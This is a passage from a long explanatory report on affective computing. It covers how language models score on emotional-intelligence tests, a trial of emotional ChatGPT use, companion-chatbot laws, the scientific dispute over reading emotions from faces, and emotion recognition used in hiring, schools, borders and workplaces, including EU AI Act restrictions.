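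The six models averaged 81% and the people 56%. Every model beat the human average by more than one standard deviation. The models dated from around the end of 2024, and companies have since replaced them with much stronger ones.

The human scores came from earlier studies whose participants were mostly students. Older or more experienced people might have done better. The models could also have been trained on some of the questions, because three of the tests are available online in full. But the GECo Regulation test is under copyright, and the models scored highest on it, so memorization is unlikely to explain the whole gap between their scores and the human ones.

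A bigger limitation is how the tests define a correct answer. Experts chose the answers for one test, and most of the others took theirs from theories of emotion or conflict. The second test in the table, for example, uses appraisal theory. A high score therefore means that the model's answers match psychologists' views of what a typical person would feel. That knowledge is useful, and many people evidently lack it, but a particular person may feel differently, as Alfonso might if he had liked his supervisor.

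The researchers also asked ChatGPT-4 to write new versions of all five tests, and 467 people took an original and its new counterpart. The old and new versions were equally difficult on average, but some pairs differed widely. ChatGPT-4's version of the STEM was much easier, with people scoring 93% on it and 69% on a short form of the original.

Choosing the best of four or five replies is also easier than thinking of one. No test of this kind can show how talking to such a model every day for a month affects people.

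### Four weeks with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, where Picard had started the field thirty years earlier, jointly studied emotional use of ChatGPT. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. Researchers would therefore learn little from an average over all users about the people to whom the chatbot matters most.

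In a randomised trial that Fang and colleagues describe in detail, the same group asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. About half of the participants were women, their average age was 40, and nearly three quarters had never used a companion chatbot.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, combining three versions of the chatbot with three kinds of conversation. The chatbot replied in text, in a neutral, professional voice, or in a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. People talked about whatever they liked, a set personal topic such as what they were grateful for, or a set impersonal topic such as how history had shaped technology. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's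 life.

By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The chatbot may not have caused either change. Every group used one, so the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the time of year could be responsible.

The clearest pattern was that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end of the month, socialised less, depended on the chatbot more and showed more problematic use. This held after the researchers adjusted for people's scores at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so the trial did not randomise the amount of use. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, without the chatbot causing the loneliness.

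Participants were randomly assigned a type of chatbot, which makes that comparison stronger. For the same amount of use, people in both voice groups were a little less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. This advantage faded with heavy use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text. However, comparing people with the same amount of use weakens the result somewhat, because the type of chatbot affected how much people used it. People with the engaging voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, so groups matched on use are not quite as random as the original ones.

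People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, impersonal conversation was associated with greater dependence. A rule that restricted only emotional conversations might therefore miss some of the people at risk. However, the differences were small, and the researchers tested many combinations, so some may be due to chance.

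Four of the researchers worked for OpenAI, whose product they were testing, and they still published results that did not flatter it.

### Rules for companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both apply to systems that maintain a human-like relationship with the user, and California's exempts bots that only do customer service.

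New York requires companion chatbots to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. California requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. If the company knows that the user is a minor, the chatbot must also suggest a break at least every three hours. Both states require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, while in California people who have suffered harm can sue the company.

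China's internet regulator went further in draft rules it published in December 2025. The draft would require companies to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use, and have a human take over the conversation if a user talked about suicide. It would also forbid companies to design services meant to replace users' social lives.

These rules in effect require companies to recognize users' emotions. A company cannot refer a suicidal user to a crisis line unless its software detects that the user is suicidal. Assessing dependence is harder still, because the trial measured it by asking people, whereas a chatbot would have to infer it from what they typed and how long they stayed.

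The evidence for reminders is weak. They make sense given the finding that heavy users fare worse, but the trial did not test whether interrupting people helps them. Its heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so it provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for three hours at a stretch.

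## Whether outward signals reveal what people feel

The new laws on companion chatbots are based on the assumption that software can work out a person's state from what they type. Face-reading software depends on a similar assumption, which psychologists have tested much more thoroughly. For about a hundred years, they have shown people photographs of faces and asked them to name the emotion, but they still disagree about what the answers prove.

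### Ekman and the Fore

When Paul Ekman began his research in the 1960s, many anthropologists believed that people learn facial expressions from their culture, much as they learn a language. Showing that students in Tokyo and Chicago read faces alike would not have disproved this, because both groups had seen the same films. Ekman therefore went to Papua New Guinea to test the Fore, a highland people who had little contact with outsiders.

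*Labels and Emotions* describes an early study from 1969. Ekman and his colleagues started with about 3,000 photographs and kept the few they judged to show "only the pure display of a single affect". Everyone in the pictures was white, and some were actors or psychiatric patients. Participants chose one of six translated labels for each picture: happiness, surprise, fear, anger, sadness or "disgust-contempt". People in the United States, Brazil and Japan mostly chose the intended label. People in New Guinea did so less often, which the researchers attributed to language barriers and an unfamiliar task.

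In a second study, published in 1971, Ekman and Friesen made the task easier. Fore adults heard a short story, such as one about a man whose child has died, and pointed to the face they thought matched it from a set of three. For most emotions, they chose the expected face roughly 80% of the time or more, compared with 33% for guessing. However, when one of the other faces showed surprise, fewer than half picked the fearful face for the fear story.

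These results are good evidence that people in very different cultures connect some facial expressions with the same situations. But the Fore were judging what a face meant, and the studies did not measure what people's faces did when a child had really died.

The most important problems with this work are in its method. Some critics are also suspicious because the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency funded much of it, but the funding does not show that the results were wrong.

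Many laboratories have since repeated the labelling experiments in other countries. People usually do better than chance, and somewhat better with faces from their own group. *Reading Faces* describes one such study, in which 50 medical students in Hong Kong labelled photographs. They mostly agreed with Western observers, but they often mistook interest for surprise and disgust for distress.

### Problems with the method

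In 1994 the psychologist James Russell published a long critique of this research. He objected especially to the forced choice, in which participants must pick a label from a short list. If a viewer thinks the man in a photograph looks determined but "determined" is not on the list, the viewer might pick "anger", which the study counts as correct. When Russell left "anger" off the list in an earlier experiment, most people agreed on another word for the standard angry face, such as "frustration". A list can also help people guess, because someone who has used five of the six labels can give the last one to the remaining face.

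The historian Ruth Leys considers the studies circular because Ekman's team picked photographs that they already thought showed pure emotions, then treated agreement with their choices as evidence that pure emotions exist. This is a fair criticism of the high scores, since picking the clearest pictures raises agreement. But selection does not explain all of the agreement, because pictures selected by Americans would not have led the Fore to the expected answers if the Fore read faces in a completely different way.

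*Faking It Isn't Making It* describes another limitation of posed photographs. A person posing fear is not afraid, so researchers have no feeling to compare with the face or with the viewer's answer. The standard pictures also leave out tears, blushing and changes in gaze, all of which people use when they look at one another.

People agree less about what a face expresses when researchers don't give them a list of emotions to choose from. *Reading Faces* mentions research in non-Western cultures where people described faces by what the person was doing. For example, they called a wide-eyed, gasping face "looking". In *Using genetic algorithms to uncover individual differences*, 105 people created their own happy, angry, fearful and sad faces with software that generated new faces from the ones they preferred. The happy faces were much alike, but the fearful and sad ones varied a great deal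 from person to person. Each person made similar faces when tested again, so the variation was not just carelessness. A second group of 108 people identified the happy and angry faces accurately but often misidentified the fearful and sad ones.

### The 2019 review

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) covers more than 1,000 findings on six emotions. Five researchers with different views of emotion spent over two years on the review, including Marsella, who had helped build the appraisal program EMA, and Aleix Martinez, a computer vision researcher.

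Someone who sees a smile and concludes that the person is happy is making a reverse inference, from a visible effect to a hidden cause. The observer needs to know what proportion of smiling people are happy, but most experiments measure what proportion of happy people smile. To get from one figure to the other, the observer also has to know how often people smile when they are not happy. Barrett and colleagues therefore set several tests for any claim that a face reveals an emotion.

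| Test | What it asks about anger | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Do people usually scowl when they are angry? | More often than chance, but not usually |
| Specificity | Do people rarely scowl when they are not angry? | No, a scowl can also mean concentration or confusion, for example |
| Generality | Do the answers hold across cultures, ages and situations? | They vary a lot, even between people in the same situation |

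The review treats rates of 20% to 39% as weak support, 40% to 69% as moderate and 70% to 90% as strong. When the review came out, Barrett said that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*. Reports of her 2026 paper put the figure at 35% for Western studies, which is also weak support by the review's standard. A separate meta-analysis pooled 76 studies with 4,487 participants. It found that people experiencing one of the six emotions made the expected face 22% of the time on average, according to *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*.

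These percentages may be too low for strong emotions. Most of the studies took place in laboratories, where an experimenter might show a short film clip that causes only mild annoyance, which may not be enough to make anyone scowl. But most everyday annoyance is mild too, and products have to deal with it.

Even professional actors do not keep to the standard facial expressions for emotions. One study examined photographs of actors performing detailed scenarios for 13 emotions. The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. Viewers also judged the same photograph differently once they had read the scenario. In an example from *Reading Faces*, viewers see disgust in an angry-looking man's face when the photograph shows him holding a soiled nappy.

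Barrett and colleagues also require validity, meaning that the person really was in the emotional state the researchers assumed. They write that studies almost never address this because nobody has an independent way to check. The problem affects evidence both for and against a link between expression and emotion. For example, a study in which only 35% of "angry" people scowled may have included some people who were not angry.

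Faces carry information about emotion, since people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. In their review, Barrett and colleagues deny only that the link is strong enough to diagnose a particular person's emotion from the face, a more moderate conclusion than some readers have made it sound. They also criticise some of their own earlier experiments, which used posed photographs and called the task "recognising" emotion.

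### How much a scowl tells an observer

Suppose a camera watches 2,000 people in a shopping centre, and 5% of them are angry. Of the angry people, 35% scowl, as do 10% of everyone else, because of the sun, a headache or a difficult text message. The 35% is the figure reported in research, while the 5% and 10% are invented.

Suppose a camera records 2,000 people, 100 of whom are angry, and that 35 of the angry people and 190 of the others scowl. If the system classifies every scowl as anger, it will flag 225 people, only 35 of whom (about 16%) are angry. It will also miss the 65 angry people who are not scowling.

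A scowl still raises the chance that somebody is angry from 5% to 16%. But if a security guard approached every scowling shopper, about five in six would not be angry. These figures depend heavily on the assumptions.

| Angry people who scowl | Others who scowl | People who are angry | Chance that a scowling person is angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 10% | 5% | 16% |
| 90% | 10% | 5% | 32% |
| 35% | 1% | 5% | 65% |
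| 70% | 30% | 5% | 11% |
| 35% | 10% | 50% | 78% |

If angry people scowled far more often, the figure would only double. It would improve much more if people who aren't angry scowled less often, because there are so many of them. The fourth row has a reliability of 70% and a specificity of 70%, which meets the review's thresholds for strong evidence, yet its result is worse than the first row's. The thresholds are useful for judging a scientific theory, but a product could meet them and still be useless.

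The last row might describe a queue at an airline desk after a cancelled flight. The faces are no easier to read there, but half the people are angry, so a scowling person is much more likely to be angry too. The employees at the desk would expect that anger without a camera, because they know the flight was cancelled.

Adding a second signal can also help. Suppose 60% of angry people shout and 10% of others do, and that scowling and shouting are otherwise unrelated. In the shopping centre, 21 angry people and 19 others would both scowl and shout, so the chance that such a person is angry is about 53%. In practice the two signals are probably related. Someone trying to follow a phone call in a noisy place may both frown and shout, and a system that ignored this would overestimate the chance that the person was angry.

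### Replies from the other side

Defenders of basic emotion theory agree that facial expressions of the same emotion vary. They attribute the variation to factors separate from the emotion, such as display rules, attempts to hide a feeling, differences in facial muscles, and measurement error. In that case, a standard angry face could exist even if angry people seldom show it. This argument may save the theory, but it doesn't make emotions easier to detect with a camera, which records only the combined effect of the emotion and these other factors.

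Ekman also disputed that his colleagues had abandoned his views. *Reading Faces* reports his 2016 survey asking emotion researchers which emotions they considered empirically established. Anger was chosen by 91%, fear by 90%, disgust by 86%, sadness by 80% and happiness by 76%, while fewer than half chose surprise, one of his original six. However, a researcher can believe that anger is a real and distinct emotion without believing that a scowl reveals it.

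Cowen and Keltner (2021), in *Semantic Space Theory*, argue that six categories were always too few. They would use data to determine how many kinds of expression there are, which words describe them best, and whether they have sharp boundaries or blend into each other. On this view, an expression can be partly awe and partly fear, so it is unsurprising that six fixed facial expressions fit real behaviour badly.

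Cowen and Keltner's best-known evidence is a study they published with researchers at Google in *Nature* in 2021. They used neural networks to identify 16 kinds of facial expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries, along with the context, such as a wedding or a sports competition. Each expression tended to occur in particular contexts, and these associations were about 70% the same across 12 regions of the world. This answers two of the objections to Ekman's work, since the videos showed everyday behaviour and nobody posed for an experimenter.

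But the network had learned its 16 expressions from human raters, all English speakers in India, so it measured how faces looked to them. Nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt. If wedding guests all over the world smile out of politeness, the study would show a consistent link between weddings and smiles whether or not the guests were happy. The 70% describes how similar the regions were to each other, not how often the network would be right about an individual face.

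The later paper *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* describes a study in which tens of thousands of people in six countries copied facial expressions and said what their own expression meant to them. A neural network found 28 dimensions of expression, whose meanings were 63% the same across the countries. This is good evidence that faces can convey far more than six emotions, but the participants were not feeling the emotions when they copied the expressions. Cowen also founded Hume AI, whose business benefits if the theory is right.

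Finer categories could make the reverse inference better or worse. If a system can distinguish a concentrating scowl from an angry one, it will wrongly label fewer people as angry. But dividing anger into several kinds also makes each kind rarer. If only 1% of the shoppers felt one particular kind and the other assumptions stayed the same, about 3% of scowling shoppers would be feeling it.

Gratch accepts the review's main finding but objects to how others have used it. In 2019 the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, recommended that regulators ban affect recognition in important decisions about people's lives. Gratch points out that the evidence the institute relied on shows only that machines cannot predict basic emotions from pictures of faces without context. That evidence has little bearing on other kinds of affective computing, such as systems that combine several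 signals and programs like EMA that predict emotions from a person's situation.

He is right about the scope of the evidence, and the shouting example shows how other signals can help. But the products that Microsoft and Amazon sold to developers returned the names of emotions for a single picture, which is almost exactly what the review criticises. Other signals also need their own evidence. Garmin's stress score, for example, was almost unrelated to the stress that students reported.

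### What Amazon's software detects

Gratch's example of Amazon's Rekognition shows how a careful technical claim about how a face looks can turn into a much broader one. Amazon's promotional material suggested the software could help with "determining if a movie is subjectively funny".

The software's developers trained it to predict what an onlooker would say about a picture of each viewer's face, though most people would assume it predicts whether viewers found the film funny. Suppose a viewer is bored but smiles because a friend keeps laughing. An onlooker who sees only the face says "happy", and so does the software's output. The software is correct by the technical definition, but it has given the cinema false information about the film. Better cameras or more labelled pictures would not fix this, because they would only make the software better at matching the onlooker.

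Amazon acknowledges the problem in its developer's guide, which *Reading Faces* quotes: "a person pretending to have a sad face might not be sad emotionally." Microsoft had a similar warning on its website. Both warnings are accurate, but the companies put them where a programmer might find them, while a recruiter or shop manager who buys the finished product may see only the word "happy" and a percentage.

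Gratch still accepts careful use of such software. A smile is some evidence that a viewer enjoyed the film, but he recommends combining it with other evidence and knowledge of the situation.

### Testing for racial and other bias

A system that predicts onlookers' judgements can also pick up their prejudices. In 2018 Lauren Rhue, then at Wake Forest University, tested this by running the official photographs of 400 professional basketball players through commercial services from Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. On average, Face++ gave Black players anger scores twice as high as those of white players, and Microsoft's service gave them contempt scores three times as high.

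Black players might have smiled less for the photographer, so Rhue also compared players with similar smiles. Face++ gave Darren Collison, who is Black, a smile score of 48.7 out of 100 and Gordon Hayward, who is white, 48.1. But it rated Collison as 27% angry and Hayward as 0.13% angry. Across all the players, Face++ rated Black players as angrier even after she allowed for how much they smiled. With Microsoft's service, the gap appeared mainly in ambiguous expressions and disappeared as smiles got wider.

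The study shows that the services scored similar smiles differently, but it cannot establish which scores were wrong because nobody knows what the players felt. Biased labels are one likely cause, since psychologists have found that some white observers see anger more readily in Black faces than in white ones. Lighting or too few Black faces in the training data could also have contributed.

The pattern extends beyond race. In 2019 and 2020 Eugenia Kim and colleagues tested four commercial systems on photographs of young, middle-aged and older adults. All four were most accurate on young faces and least accurate on old ones, but accuracy was similar for men and women. *Emotionally adaptive support*, a review of affective computing for mental health, however, cites a study of automatic depression detection that found differences by gender, and another in which models trained in one culture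 did worse in others.

Some errors occur before the software tries to identify an emotion. Gratch's laboratory found that a commercial program it used was much less accurate at detecting Black faces. In one of the laboratory's pictures, the software mistook a woman's name tag for the only face and tried to interpret its expression. More varied training pictures can reduce such mistakes, but they would not remove a bias in the labels. A system could also be equally accurate for every group and still be poor at detecting feelings.

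### What machine learning adds to the argument

In 2005, emotion recognition software rated the Mona Lisa as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry (Northeastern Global News, *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?*, 2026). The numbers add up to 100% because the program had to divide its rating among the emotions on its list. It had no way to indicate that she was thinking, or that none of the listed emotions applied.

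Some scientists hoped that better software would settle the dispute over whether emotions come in fixed types. According to InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), a 2026 paper by Barrett and colleagues in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* examined machine-learning studies from both sides and found that the models had reproduced the assumptions and examples their designers gave them, which left the dispute unresolved.

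Researchers' beliefs about emotion can lead them to design studies that are unlikely to contradict those beliefs, even if they report the results honestly. In an invented example, one team believes there are six emotions, so it trains a network to sort clear, labeled pictures of six expressions. The network gets 95% right, and the team concludes that the six emotions are real. A second team believes that emotions vary with the situation, so it records people in many settings and has an algorithm group similar recordings without labels. The groups do not match any emotion words, and the team concludes that fixed emotions do not exist.

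*Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing* (2026) points out that several widely used datasets, including EmoDB for speech and FER-2013 for faces, label emotions using a fixed set of basic categories. It also examines recordings that annotators both categorized and rated for valence, arousal and dominance. The ratings often did not fit the category, and the annotators frequently disagreed.

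*Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* (2025) reanalysed an earlier brain-scan study that had linked patterns of brain activity to 34 emotion categories. The new analysis, which made fewer assumptions about how the data should be organised, did not find the original links but did find large differences between individuals. *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (2025) compared the internal representations of AI models with human ratings of 34 emotion categories and reached a different conclusion. One component of a model might correspond to anxiety, excitement and fear together, as well as to a scale such as arousal. The study takes this as strong support for Cowen and Keltner's theory that emotions are both categories and matters of degree. A sceptic could reply that models trained on human writing and pictures would learn how people talk about emotions,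 whether or not that matches what emotions are.

Barrett's criticism also applies to her own side. Researchers who use an algorithm without labels still have to decide which measurements to include and what counts as similar, so the algorithm's failure to find six groups does not prove that there are none. Barrett is also one of the founders of the theory of constructed emotion. When other researchers proposed that basic emotion theory could explain bodily states and her theory could explain feelings, Barrett, Atzil and colleagues rejected the idea in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion* (2025), arguing that the two theories are irreconcilable.

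People also make the mistake of judging feelings from outward signs without any software. InternetUA reports that a Texas court sentenced Melissa Lucio to death in 2008 after a Texas Ranger testified that her lowered head and averted eyes were signs of guilt. Barrett and other scientists gave an opinion that nobody can determine feelings or guilt from a face, which helped halt her execution in 2022. An appeals court declined to overturn the verdict in 2026.

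The 2026 paper recommends testing the same varied data under different theories and taking voice, words and context into account. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* (2025) is more optimistic about machine learning but also recommends using recordings of natural behaviour. In one useful experiment, researchers would record a few hundred people for several weeks and often ask them how they felt. They could then compare a model that uses the same six categories for everyone with one that learns each person's habits, testing which better predicts what people report on days not used to train either model.

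## Emotion recognition at work, in schools and at borders, and its limits

Jodie, the autistic woman in Picard's memoir, chose to wear her wristband and decided who saw the graph. She could have stopped wearing the wristband if the readings had seemed wrong. A call-centre agent cannot opt out of software that an employer has bought, and may never see the scores it produces. When someone buys a system to measure other people, the buyer decides how many errors are acceptable, but the people being measured suffer the consequences.

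| Use | Who buys the system | Who gets a score | What a wrong score can cost that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress watch | The wearer | The wearer | Some needless worry |
| Advertising test | An advertiser | Viewers, as an average | Almost nothing |
| Video interview | An employer | An applicant | The job |
| Attention headband | A school | A pupil | Trouble with a teacher or parent |
| Border interview | A government | A traveller | A search, a delay or a refusal |
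| Call-centre monitoring | An employer | An agent | A bonus, a promotion or the job |

These errors are also harder to notice. Someone wearing a stress watch knows roughly how they feel, but a recruiter who turns down an applicant because of a low score never sees that person do the job. Boyd and Andalibi (2023), in *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*, studied patent applications for such systems and warn that their failures can influence important decisions without being noticed.

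Errors also matter less when results are combined across a group. Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* describes a conference in Liverpool in February 2020 where 24 discreetly placed cameras scored visitors' faces for "happiness" and "engagement". A few misread faces would hardly change the overall result there, as in Affectiva's advertising tests. Barrett told the magazine that judging individuals is more treacherous, because any system that is less than perfectly accurate will end up discriminating against somebody.

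### HireVue's video interviews

HireVue, a company in Utah, let employers interview applicants without an interviewer. Applicants recorded their answers to set questions, and software analysed their words, voices and facial movements. By late 2019 more than 100 employers, including Unilever and Hilton, were using these automated assessments, and over a million people had taken one. Facial movements could account for up to 29% of an applicant's score.

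HireVue recorded an employer's existing staff answering the questions, looked for features that set the better performers apart, and scored applicants on the same features. Employers then used the scores to decide whom to consider further. The software did not have to name an emotion, and in principle it could work without anyone knowing what a raised eyebrow means, as long as raised eyebrows go with good work. But it could also favour applicants who resemble the existing staff. Gratch notes that software rates people as more likely to be smiling as they look down, so an applicant's score might also depend on the height of the laptop.

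In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained about HireVue to the US Federal Trade Commission. HireVue left facial analysis out of new assessments from 2020, and in January 2021 it announced that it had dropped the feature. It said its analysis of language had improved so much that faces no longer added much to the predictions. This is compatible with the 29% figure, because facial data can count heavily in a score while mostly duplicating what the words show. But it means that applicants had been giving up a good deal of privacy for very little gain in accuracy.

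HireVue continued to analyse text and vocal tone, and Scientific American reported that it had brought in an outside auditor to check for bias, which few of its competitors did. Such an audit is worth doing, but it does not show that the scores predict who will do the job well, because choosing candidates at random would also pass.

Other companies still analysed faces. Airtame, a maker of screen-sharing devices with about 100 employees, hired the Munich company Retorio to assess applicants from 60-second answers to two or three questions. Retorio's software estimated five personality traits from face, voice and text, and recruiters received a ranked list of applicants. The Airtame executive who bought the system showed the magazine a chart in which the performance of several recent sales recruits matched their personality scores. The chart covered only a few people, all of whom Airtame had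 hired, so it could not show whether applicants at the bottom of the list would have sold less.

### Attention scores in the classroom

In 2019 pupils at a primary school in Jinhua, in eastern China, wore headbands from BrainCo, a Massachusetts-based company. Electrodes on the forehead and behind the ears picked up electrical activity from the brain, and software turned it into an attention score. A light on the front glowed red if the child seemed to be concentrating and blue if the child seemed distracted. The teacher received the scores on a computer, and parents could see them too.

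The score did not determine a grade or a place at the school, but a blue light on the forehead was still a problem for the child. The measurement was also doubtful. Frowning or a loose electrode can disturb such a signal, and a child who is concentrating hard may be thinking about something other than the lesson. After videos of the class caused an outcry online that October, the local education authority told the school to stop using the headbands.

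A secondary school in Hangzhou had tried cameras the year before. They scanned the class every 30 seconds, logged whether pupils were reading, writing or slumped on the desk, and classified their expressions with labels such as happy, angry and surprised. Pupils can learn to get a good reading from a camera more easily than from a headband, because they only have to look interested.

### The iBorderCtrl trial

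iBorderCtrl was a research project to speed up checks at the European Union's borders. The EU gave it about 4.5 million euros, and it ran from September 2016 to August 2019. Travellers would sit at a webcam before their trip while an animated border guard asked questions, such as what was in their suitcase. Software from Manchester Metropolitan University tracked 38 small facial movements and estimated whether each answer was a lie. On arrival, a human guard would see the resulting risk score and decide whether to question the traveller further.

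The researchers had first tested the lie detector on 32 people who were playing a role, and it was right about three quarters of the time. That would be a poor rate at a border, where most people tell the truth. Suppose 10,000 travellers take the interview, 100 of them lie, and the software classifies three quarters of each group correctly. It would flag 75 liars and 2,475 honest travellers, so 97% of the people it flags would have told the truth.

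The project tried the system with volunteers in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. A journalist from *The Intercept* took the test at the Serbian–Hungarian border in 2019 and answered all sixteen questions honestly, but the software classified four answers as false. The project ended that year, and no EU country put the lie detector into regular use. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, went to court to obtain the project's documents. He won access to some of them in 2021, but in 2023 the EU's highest court rejected his appeal for more.

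### Smiling to open a door

According to Northeastern Global News, a Canon subsidiary set the doors at its Beijing office in 2020 to open when employees smiled. What became of the doors is unclear. The system could not have been a good measure of morale, because unhappy employees would still smile to get in. It made looking cheerful part of the job, even for people who never met a customer.

Software can also fail to detect a smile. In 2020, Carsten Schwemmer and colleagues ran official pictures of members of the US Congress through several companies' image services. The researchers judged that 86% of the men and 91% of the women were smiling. Google's service gave the "smile" label to more than 90% of the women but fewer than 25% of the men. A door that opened only when such a detector found a smile would shut out most of the smiling men.

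In 2026 Burger King announced Patty, an AI chatbot for employees' headsets that tracks whether cashiers forget to say "please" and "thank you", according to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026). This is a more modest measurement than a mood score because it doesn't require guessing what the cashier felt. A cashier can also dispute it by playing back the recording.

### How workers see it

Estimates of how common such systems are depend on how "emotion AI" is defined. The Conversation's *Emotion-tracking AI on the job* puts the share of large US employers that use emotion AI on their staff at over 50%. According to the consulting firm Gartner, nearly two thirds of large US companies monitor employees in some form. If both figures are right, most employers that monitor staff also try to infer their feelings, which seems unlikely unless "emotion AI" includes simple software for sorting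 survey comments and emails.

*Emotion AI will not fix workplace*, a University of Michigan review, summarises the claims of 229 vendors and 86 patent applications. The claimed benefits are unbiased hiring, a better choice of candidates, and staff who perform and feel better. When Nazanin Andalibi and her colleagues asked American workers what they expected, about a third saw no benefit to themselves, though some expected help with stress or safety. About half mentioned privacy, and roughly a third feared that an employer would accept a wrong inference at face value.

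Many of these workers were imagining the technology, so their answers are better evidence of what people fear than of what happens to them. But the fear can do harm even if the scores are accurate. One participant with several health conditions expected that knowing about the analysis would be bad for their mental health. Others thought they would have to fake the right feelings for the software as well as for customers and managers, which would also make the readings less accurate. If agents learn that the system rewards a cheerful voice, they will soon put one on, and the employer will learn less from the readings.

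### What the patents describe

*Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026), a *Financial Times* column that *The Irish Times* reprinted in August, looks at what technology companies might do next. It describes how an executive at the office-rental company WeWork suggested using cameras and microphones to track people's moods. WeWork had built a prototype, which gave a high score to anyone with an uncomfortable smile. The idea went no further, and the company later went bankrupt.

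The column then lists patent filings from Microsoft on recording body language and expressions in meetings, from Amazon and Nvidia on inferring emotion from sound, and from Meta on the wearable that would track its owner's mood all day. It notes that most patents never become products. Several of these filings have little to do with managing staff. Meta's stated aim is to tailor workouts, according to 404 Media's *Meta Patents AI Device That Tracks Your Emotions* (2026), and Amazon has tried to patent emotion recognition for its smart speakers. The Daily Upside's *Microsoft may use emotion detection for richer work meetings* describes a system of animations that gives users some control. They can tell the software to treat a resting face that looks like a frown as neutral, or hide their negative emotions altogether.

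A filing by Snap, which makes Snapchat, is a much clearer case of what worries people. According to The Daily Upside's *Snap patent brings emotion detection to workplace surveillance*, the filing proposes recording "stress", "anger" and "negative attitude to work" in an employee's record. Employers could use the record to lay off poor performers and promote staff with "a positive attitude towards customers". The filing gives a furrowed brow as an example of a negative sign, so a worker who frowns when concentrating could lose a promotion.

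Jeffrey Stanton, who studies workplace monitoring at Syracuse University, told a columnist that cameras that track expressions could be useful if employers did not use them for "negative feedback". Staff might well accept a promise not to do so from an employer they trusted. But once the data exist, a manager choosing between two people for one post will be tempted to look.

### Calls for a ban, and companies that pulled back

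In its December 2019 report, the AI Now Institute made a ban on affect recognition in important decisions its first recommendation. It also wanted companies to stop deploying the technology in the meantime. As the previous section explained, Gratch objected that the evidence was too narrow for a general ban.

The two sides were closer than this suggests. AI Now's proposed ban covered only decisions that affect people's lives and opportunities, and Gratch also called for particular care in hiring and policing. He wrote that every application should have evidence to support it. While that evidence is missing, AI Now would have prohibited the use, whereas Gratch's position leaves the judgement to buyers, who he says are easily confused about what the software measures. For hiring, AI Now had the better argument, because an applicant rejected because of an untested score has no practical way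 to test it.

By 2021, according to Scientific American, Ekman himself had come to see the technology as a serious threat to privacy and wanted it heavily regulated.

HireVue had already stopped analysing faces when Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would withdraw its emotion scores. New customers lost access at once, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023. Microsoft also withdrew its estimates of age, gender, smiles, hair and make-up. It cited privacy, the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, and the difficulty of drawing the same inference across regions and groups of people. It made an exception for Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to its blind users, including the faces of other people.

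Individual companies made these decisions, and others did not have to follow them. Amazon kept emotion estimates in Rekognition. Imentiv AI, a Californian start-up, offers to read job candidates' emotions from their faces and voices, although HireVue had decided that similar analysis was not worth the trouble.

### What the EU AI Act prohibits

The EU AI Act (2024) defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data are personal data, such as facial images, that come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Voice, heartbeat and gait therefore count, but the content of a written message does not.

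Recital 18 of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, lists examples of emotions, including anger, shame and amusement. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a system that warns a sleepy lorry driver does not count as emotion recognition. It also excludes the detection of an obvious expression or gesture, such as a smile, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion, such as happiness.

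On that reading, Canon's doors might be legal under this part of the Act, because they only needed to detect a smile. This is strange, since an employee may dislike having to smile at a door whatever the software infers. But it is consistent with the definition, which concerns a machine's inferences about someone's feelings.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", except for medical or safety reasons. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) notes that the article does not use the term "emotion recognition system" or mention biometric data, but that official guidance connects the ban to the Act's definition of that term. That guidance, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), is not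 binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

The EU AI Act's workplace restrictions also cover recruitment and probation, so an employer could not use a system that infers applicants' emotions from their faces. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* lists two more of the Commission's examples of restricted uses: analysing the emotional tone of a team's video calls, and using supermarket cameras to see whether employees are happy. The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly, so an employer cannot use the medical exception for general monitoring of stress or burnout.

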